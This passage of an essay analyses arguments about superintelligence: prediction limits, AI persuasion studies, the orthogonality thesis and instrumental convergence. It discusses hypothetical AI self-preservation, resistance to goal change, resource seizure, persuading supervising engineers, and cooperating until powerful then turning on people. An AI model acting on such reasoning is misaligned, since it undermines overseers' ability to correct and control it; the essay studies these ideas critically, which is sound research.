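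Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will forever be impossible. In the airport example, you can arrive safely without predicting any of the turns, but your friend might also drive through red lights to get you there on time. Yampolskiy notes that there are infinitely many paths to any goal and that most have bad side effects. If we can predict only that the machine will reach its goal, we don't know what it will do to other things on the way. To call it safe, we also need to predict those side effects, and a definition of intelligence isn't enough to do that.

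He quotes two writers who think we can predict more. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That prediction depends on the machine's goals as well as its abilities. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. This requires no assumption about its goals, and a similar approach is possible with mathematics.

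### Limits on every mind

People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence can only draw against a careful person. Superintelligence is defined as being better than any human, but we can't infer from that comparison how far it's possible to surpass humans at a particular task.

Even in chess, where skill matters a great deal, the result depends on the position. If one side has only a king and the other has a king and queen, a competent player with the queen can normally force checkmate within ten moves, even against the best chess program in the world.

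Arbital adds the qualification that every game takes place in the real world. A machine that can't win at noughts and crosses might get a message out and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. This doesn't change the mathematics of the game, but it is a fair warning that our description of a problem may leave out some of the machine's options.

Some mathematical limits are much harder to find. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply large matrices constantly, especially when they run AI systems. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. Faster methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.37 by 2024, and many researchers hoped to reach 2, the goal described in Quanta Magazine's 2021 article *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*.

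In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, written by one of its internal models, that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't go below 9/4. It also published a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, covering methods that only add, subtract and multiply. The company had already shown in October that methods can get as close to 9/4 as one likes, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The computer-checked version shows that a method without division needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, however many additions and subtractions it uses. The paper gives the same minimum for methods that also divide, counting multiplications and divisions together. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости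 умножения матриц* (2026), the proof uses another task, checking several lists for repeated items. Anyone who could multiply matrices faster than the limit could also check the lists with fewer operations than that task requires.

Without division, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes at least 500 million operations, compared with a trillion for the school method, so no superintelligence will ever do it with 400 million. The definition of superintelligence doesn't establish whether any method can reduce the exponent in the operation count to 2.1, though someone in 2021 might reasonably have predicted that a superintelligence would find one.

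But the limit applies only to methods that work for every pair of matrices, give exact answers and use only the four operations of arithmetic. A superintelligence might get by with approximate answers, work with matrices that are mostly zeros, or find a way to run AI that involves fewer matrices. It could also build chips that perform each operation faster, since the theorem limits only the number of operations.

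Prediction has a different kind of limit. Small errors in our knowledge of today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that the error starts at *e* and doubles every *T* days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts for

*T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Halving the initial error adds only one doubling time, *T* days. The table shows what better measurements would achieve if the error doubled every two days.

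| Reduction in the initial error | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. A superintelligence could improve on today's forecasts by making better use of the data, but it would need enormously better measurements to forecast next year's storms.

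AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. The uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let us predict only about four more bounces.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes how writers such as Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, use limits on prediction to argue for limits on intelligence itself. The argument is good against a machine that foresees everything, but weaker against one that reacts to events. Nobody can predict a pinball's thirteenth bounce, but a skilful player can keep the ball in play for a long time by responding to each bounce. Similarly, a superintelligence that can't predict the economy a year ahead might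 still achieve its economic goals by checking often and correcting its course.

### From intelligence to power

Many predictions about superintelligence concern its power over the world, and they need a premise linking intelligence to power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticises such a premise in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's 2014 book. He attributes to Bostrom the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

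Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans vastly more power than other apes. Davis replies that the much larger increase earlier in the history of animals had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent computer to compare to us as we do to mice. Davis asks whether it might instead compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them. He also thinks Bostrom's scenarios give the machine "virtual omnipotence", with almost no limit on what it could invent or whom it could manipulate.

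Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never claims a superintelligence would be omnipotent. He argued that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though humans can't do many things, and that a machine could have the same kind of advantage over us. He also called Davis's version of the step from intelligence to power too strong, or else trivial, "if we're using the word 'intelligence' to pick out a specific kind of power".

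If we define a superintelligence as powerful, we no longer have to ask whether it would be powerful, but we do have to ask whether a machine that excels at mental tasks would count as one. An argument that calls a machine superintelligent because it excels at mental tasks, then concludes that it must be powerful by definition, is invalid because it uses the word in two different senses.

Bensinger prefers the second meaning. He describes intelligence as the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or the details of the environment. It is hard to find any power that fits this description completely. For example, the chess program with a lone king can't save the game even though it is as skilled as before.

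Bostrom himself had made a similar point in a passage that Bensinger quotes. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, Bostrom wrote, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might just be extremely good at intelligence tests.

Bensinger's better argument is about speed. Davis had written that a faster machine only saves time, because a machine a tenth as fast can do all the same things if we wait ten times as long. Bensinger replies that we should worry about exactly this ability to save time. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. Such a person could plausibly become immensely rich and powerful.

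This is a convincing answer to Davis's remark, especially where people and machines compete. A chess player who has a year for each move has a large advantage over an equally skilled player who has a minute. The comparison with time travel is less convincing, because the traveller takes modern technology along. A traveller with only the knowledge would have to find ore, build furnaces and persuade many blacksmiths to help. Bensinger admits in a footnote that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it might take longer than the thinking, and people would then find it easier to monitor the machine.

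### Do institutions set the pace?

Some researchers think obstacles of this kind are the main reason to doubt predictions of sudden change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

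Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A superintelligence might design promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the need to check that drugs are safe. They criticise "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles. But they don't treat the obstacles as permanent, and they ask how regulators could make trials faster and whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests.

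Arguments from the definition of superintelligence have a gap. We can't infer from the definition how long a regulator takes to approve a drug, or how long a liver takes to show damage from one.

Institutions slow down only those who have to go through them. A company needs approval to sell a drug, but someone who uses AI to break into computers doesn't ask for permission. Governments can also move quickly when they are afraid of a rival, and may drop their own rules to do so. Even a machine that had to go through institutions might get through them much faster if it were good enough at persuading the people who make the decisions.

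Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this calls for better defences, and they describe society's resilience as the most neglected protection against AI's risks. But this reply shows that their view also depends on the empirical premise that AI can't easily get around institutions or win them over. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can win them over.

### How persuasive can a machine be?

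By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive in text conversations than any group of humans researchers had tested against them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

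The study gave the human persuaders strong support and incentives. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the 56 debaters returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

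| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

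This fits the prediction that machines can surpass people at persuasion. The AI clearly outperformed the coached debaters, moving opinions by about 13 or 14 points out of 100 compared with nearly 10 for the debaters. But an effect of that size is far from an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when they limited its replies to human speed and length. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply, rather than from some insight into people that debaters lack.

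Research on conspiracy theories points the same way. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points and was not detectably less effective than an AI that was trying to persuade. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference either. The AI was much less effective when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence.

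If persuasion depends on evidence, it should be harder to convince people of things without it. This is only partly reassuring, because people may not check. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which chatbots shifted some voters' views by up to 10 points. Most of the claims researchers checked were accurate, but some of the persuasive ones were false.

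All these experiments put people into conversations meant to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

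Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The effect of an open conversation also fades. In the election studies, about half of it remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. But even a third of 0.36 would be more than three times the effect of the secret campaign. The chatbot was limited by a lack of opportunity, since people mostly use chatbots for other things and can't be made to sit through an argument about economic policy.

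Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that beats expert persuaders in experiments, yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of matching effects in the real world. Successful secret campaigns might be hard to detect, so this doesn't prove that there are none. But the lack of evidence is what we would expect if getting people's attention is harder than winning the argument.

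The experiments don't test some of what people fear from a superintelligence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A machine that could lie, threaten or pay people would have more options than a chatbot that argues about policy. It might also need to persuade only a few people. The engineers who supervise an AI system already spend their working days reading what it writes, so it wouldn't have to compete for their attention.

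## Does being superintelligent settle what a system wants?

How a superintelligence uses its abilities depends on its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the "orthogonality thesis". It conflicts with the view that great abilities and good goals go together, which people often hold and which Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe as an unspoken assumption about AI.

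Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, at right angles, which is what "orthogonal" means. Nearly every point on the graph represents a possible mind. One might be a superintelligence that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another might be one that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

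Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A satnav has a little of this skill. It can find a fast route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver plans to rob, and a better satnav would find a faster route to either. If intelligence is only skill of this kind, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence.

### Possible, buildable or likely?

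It is easy to slide from this point to much stronger conclusions. These three claims need different support:

- A superintelligence with almost any final goal is possible.
- People could build a superintelligence with almost any final goal.
- People are likely to build one whose goal is bad for them.

Only the claim about possibility comes close to following from the concept of superintelligence, and even that claim needs further support. Bostrom's definition shows that the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maker doesn't contradict itself, but not that anyone could build one, just as the locksmith's definition didn't show that anyone could make a perfect lock.

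Armstrong argues that such a machine could also exist physically. Suppose somebody builds an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent program could query it to find which action would lead to the most paperclips, and then take that action. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maker, so anyone who thinks such a system is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an oracle. The argument is persuasive as long as a machine can answer questions that well without having goals that interfere with its answers.

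It is less certain that people could build a superintelligence with any goal they like, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support for the idea in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much of a chosen reward as it can. Designers can choose almost any reward, including a pointless one, and the system will become good at earning it. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks from just any reward. If broad ability requires a particular kind of training, that training might also limit the system's goals.

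*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an evolved organism's intelligence can't be wholly separate from its values, because what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be right, but a system that needs some values to learn doesn't necessarily need good ones. For example, wolves and sheep both learn what helps them survive, but their interests conflict.

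How likely a system is to have a bad goal depends on what its designers want and how well their methods work. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, replies that even the paperclip goal is complicated. The designers would have to decide whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether a paperclip still counts if there is no paper left to hold.

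Some readers take the orthogonality thesis to mean that all goals are about equally likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong's wording for suggesting this, and says he probably meant only that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. A typewriter can produce any sequence of letters, but that doesn't tell us how many books are gibberish. A commenter on the online essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* considers the thesis obviously true in principle and obviously false in practice, because some combinations are much easier to build than others.

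*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. Armstrong thinks this is also the thesis's main lesson for designers, who have to work on a machine's goals separately from its intelligence.

### Would a superintelligence notice its mistake?

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the concept of superintelligence, arguing that a truly superintelligent machine would recognise a monstrous plan as a mistake.

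Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises a scenario in which people program a superintelligence to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. We would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, so he finds it odd to call a machine that does it superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's example of a machine that values smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard asked how a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny picture from a human face.

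Loosemore's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be inaccurate and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When its programmers object to the drip, it learns that the plan is probably an error.
3. An intelligent system corrects its errors.
4. So the machine drops the plan.

A machine that kept acting on its conclusions as if they were beyond question, while knowing that they might be wrong, would be following what Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects that even a badly designed machine would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context, as human brains do.

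But "error" can mean a departure from what the programmers meant or a failure by the machine's own standards. The drip is an error in the first sense, but it is one in the second sense only if the machine aims to do what the programmers meant. A tax lawyer who exploits a loophole may understand what the legislators intended, and reminding her of it won't change her advice. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he denies that a ghost in the machine reads over its code and decides whether to obey it.

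Loosemore's argument is stronger against stories about machines that do try to follow their programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve of everything it did. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. This is a fair question, but such a machine would be safe because its programmers had successfully given it that rule, and intelligence alone wouldn't supply it.

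Critics have also accused Loosemore of the "No True Scotsman" fallacy. In the usual example, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, meets one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. Loosemore seems to be saying that no true superintelligence would use the drip. He answered that the charge doesn't apply when there are independent reasons for the claim. If somebody blames a sea slug for biting off a swimmer's leg, we can reply, without redefining "sea slug", that sea slugs can't bite through bone.

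Loosemore is right about sea slugs. But his independent reason is the supposed contradiction, and a machine can understand its programmers and ignore them without contradicting itself. He could refuse to call such a machine superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. He makes a similar complaint about the other side, accusing Legg and Hutter of "sleight of hand" for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Neither definition can settle how a real machine would behave.

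*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents a more modest version of Loosemore's argument. We can't assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions, since even current language models can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence misunderstands its instructions, but it is less relevant to a machine that understands them and wants something else.

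### Hume and Kant

Philosophers disagreed about whether reason determines what we want long before anyone discussed AI. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't make anyone act. Believing that a charity saves lives won't make you give it money unless you also want to save lives, or want something else that giving would bring. On this view, a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

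Chalmers points out that if Kant is right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Later machines would also be harder to control, because they might reject the values people gave earlier ones. He leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He adds that discussions of AI tend to assume a design in which goals are independent of reasoning, and that it isn't obvious that all AI systems, or people, work that way.

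Bostrom argues that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A machine might still have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

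Petersen doubts even that, and borrows a version of the example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street's character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She plans badly because what she wants now conflicts with what she will want on Tuesday.

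This suggests that good planning rules out some final goals, but not cruel ones. As the philosopher Allan Gibbard observed, a tyrant could consistently want to maximise suffering every day of the week. Petersen therefore needs a further premise, that any superintelligence will hold certain beliefs that make a consistent agent behave ethically. That premise doesn't follow from a definition of intelligence as skill at planning.

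### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence rely on two meanings of the word. They set out the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

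"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that each premise of the standard argument for AI risk is true if interpreted charitably, but that the two rely on different meanings of "intelligence". The premise that humans would lose control of a superintelligent system, which includes the intelligence explosion, requires general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities and more. The premise that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion that AI is an existential risk doesn't follow from them.

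Suppose we use the instrumental meaning throughout. A Go program can far surpass people at choosing moves, but it has no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that bribery or murder might help. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep deciding which battles matter. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would never wonder whether winning at Go matters.

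Suppose we use the general meaning throughout. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so a machine with all human abilities should be able to do the same. The orthogonality thesis then needs a new argument.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum post from 2018, had already found three meanings in Bostrom's 2014 book. Intelligence is sometimes the ability to do most human mental tasks, sometimes a single measurable quantity, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. The post rates how likely each step in Bostrom's argument is under each meaning:

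| Step in the argument | Human mental abilities | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid intelligence explosion | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Wide range of powers, such as hacking and persuasion | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

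No column has every step rated as likely, but several ratings are debatable. A sufficiently good planner might learn hacking and persuasion because they would help its plans. One reader replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. The reader also noted that people can know literature deeply and be talented at moral philosophy and still want terrible things. So the "highly unlikely" rating for absurd goals depends on the disputed assumption that a mind able to reason well about morality will act on its conclusions.

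### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine can use any kind of reasoning, including ethical reasoning, to serve its goal. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to exchange a bad goal for a better one, and he considers each of them:

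| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligence by definition has this human ability |
| It can reflect on its final goals but doesn't | Sometimes, perhaps depending on its design |
| It reflects but keeps the same final goal | Yes, except in special situations |
| It changes its goal but doesn't act on the new one | No, because a machine's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve |

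He expects a machine to keep its goal because it has to judge any change by some standard. Suppose a paperclip maker considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it chooses whichever option will lead to more of them, which is usually keeping its current goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it and all the paperclips that machine could find, but offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it changed its goal, since “changing” would then lead to more paperclips.

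Müller and Cannon also complained that a Go machine is supposed to be able to think of killing everyone to improve its chances, but not to think that killing everyone "has negative utility". Häggström replies that it could consider both thoughts but wouldn't accept both as true. If "utility" means games won, killing everyone has no negative utility as long as it doesn't reduce the number of games the machine wins. Greater intelligence would help the machine avoid the false belief that it does have negative utility in this sense. If "negative utility" means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree that killing everyone has negative utility without caring about that.

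The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

The claim that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal is close to being true by definition, and we can't tell from the definition whether a machine that somebody builds will be one. Häggström, who defends the claim, admits that his argument is a bit circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

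He also says that three things would have to be true for him to be wrong: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* takes a similar possibility more seriously and gives the thesis only about a 50% chance of being true. Even if the Tall Order held, people might not be safe. Bostrom's 2014 book considers the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a moral machine might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

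Parts of the Tall Order are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. 41%, including some of the same people, accepted or leaned towards "internalism", the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it.

Dung argues that internalism wouldn't protect us, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't limit how a machine can behave. If a machine wrote excellent papers on ethics, said that killing is wrong, and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

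Häggström and Dung have a good answer to the charge that the argument is invalid. We can use the general meaning of "intelligence" throughout, because being able to reason about ethics doesn't include caring about the answer. But this makes the orthogonality thesis harder to defend. The thesis was nearly true by definition when "intelligence" had Bostrom's narrow meaning, but with the general meaning it is a substantive claim that a mind with every human ability, including the ability to reconsider its goals, could still keep almost any goal.

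Müller and Cannon are right that this claim needs its own support, since people sometimes change their goals after reflection. Dung suggests that humans' final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up after reflection. Alternatively, AI systems might differ from people, because training fixes their goals separately from their reasoning. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are empirical claims about people and machines.

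Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, thinks an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal. This wouldn't necessarily make it safer, and he asks how confident we could be that its new goal would include respect for human beings. Häggström also considers a possibility between the two extremes, in which a machine's goals drift until they settle at one of a limited number of stable points. Designers would then need to start the machine near a good stable point.

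Häggström points out that an existential risk needs only a probability above zero, so doubt about the Tall Order is enough for the conclusion to stand. If you think the Tall Order has a 25% chance of being true, and that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the Tall Order is false and a 0% chance if it is true, your overall estimate is 15%. Most of the disagreement would be about the 20%, which depends on what people build and how well they control its goals.

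## Would almost any superintelligence seek resources and self-preservation?

We may be able to predict some of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its ultimate goals, because very different goals often require the same means. Someone who wants to become a surgeon and someone who wants to open a restaurant both need money and need to stay alive.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* under the name "instrumental convergence". He argued that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range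 of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading because people can pursue an intermediate goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, if nobody has changed its goal, and if it has more and faster chips. The same conditions would help a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

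Bostrom thinks even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then use spare resources to count them again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has no better use for the resources, it will keep checking indefinitely.

He also gives exceptions. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as its goal survives. A machine might change its own goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent may not need much intelligence of its own if it has reliable advisers, or if its way of life demands little thought. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

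### What the argument takes for granted

The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The system has final goals about what happens in the world. (Empirical.)
2. Those goals reach far enough into the future for survival and resources to pay off. (Empirical.)
3. The system is more likely to achieve its goals if it survives, keeps them and has more resources. (Plausible for most goals, and provable in some simple models.)
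4. Pursuing these things is worth the cost and risk, compared with trading or doing as it is told. (Empirical.)
5. The system recognises this and acts on it. (Close to definitional, if intelligence is skill at planning.)

A satnav plans routes well but has no goals about the world, so it has no reason to stop you switching it off. A system can also have a goal that it would achieve too soon for the argument to apply. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its mind would delay the milk.

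Even the premise about success is less clear than it looks, because whether an action improves the chances of success depends on the alternative. Bribing an official may make you more likely to get a permit than doing nothing would, but less likely than filling in the form would. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that dangerous forms of convergence aren't supported by either of two accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal, one based on probability and the other on fit.

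Predictions of catastrophe depend mostly on the premise about cost and risk. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can earn enough money to buy 2,000 tonnes of steel over its lifetime. It could instead try to seize a million tonnes, but people will switch it off if it fails. If it values every paperclip equally, seizing the steel is the better plan as long as the chance of success is above 0.2%. If there are only 4,000 tonnes to seize, the chance has to be above 50%. The machine's goal is the same in both cases, so we can't predict its choice from the goal alone.

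Bostrom's most dramatic predictions, such as a sphere of machinery spreading through space, are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He acknowledges that an agent with rivals of similar power might not find expansion worthwhile, and that nobody fully understands how rivals would change what it has reason to do. He also warns that a machine that calculates pi might cooperate with people until doing so no longer brings it more digits, and then turn on them. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it became powerful.

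### Must a superintelligence maximise expected utility?

Many versions of the argument assume that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility. A system does this if it acts as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. For example, it would choose a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 (and otherwise nothing) over a guaranteed outcome worth 4, because the gamble's expected utility is 5.

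One reason for this assumption is the "money pump" argument. Suppose Clara prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome, and will always pay £1 to swap her ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Paris. A travel agent swaps it for Rome, then Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Paris. Clara now has the ticket she started with and is £3 poorer. No utility function fits her preferences, because Rome's utility would have to be higher than Paris's, Paris's higher than Oslo's, and Oslo's higher than Rome's. According to this argument, a superintelligence would be too clever to lose money like this, so its preferences must fit a utility function.

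Bostrom isn't persuaded by a related argument, in which a bookmaker exploits someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability. He replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from some inconsistency. It might also gain by saving the effort of removing every inconsistency.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. So if we know only that a superintelligence maximises some utility function, we can't infer that it will seek resources or that it has goals in any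 ordinary sense.

Clara's trades can be explained in the same way. If she enjoys swapping tickets, or values the whole history of her trades, she may have got good value for her £3. The money pump makes her look foolish only if we assume that she cares about which ticket she ends up with and how much money she has left. The argument therefore assumes that a superintelligence will care about outcomes, so it can't be used to prove this.

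*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to Shah, accepts his logic but says he misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a weaker connection, in which the arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour but not a guarantee of it. This is plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes to some extent, since it will notice that repeatedly ending up where it started is wasteful.

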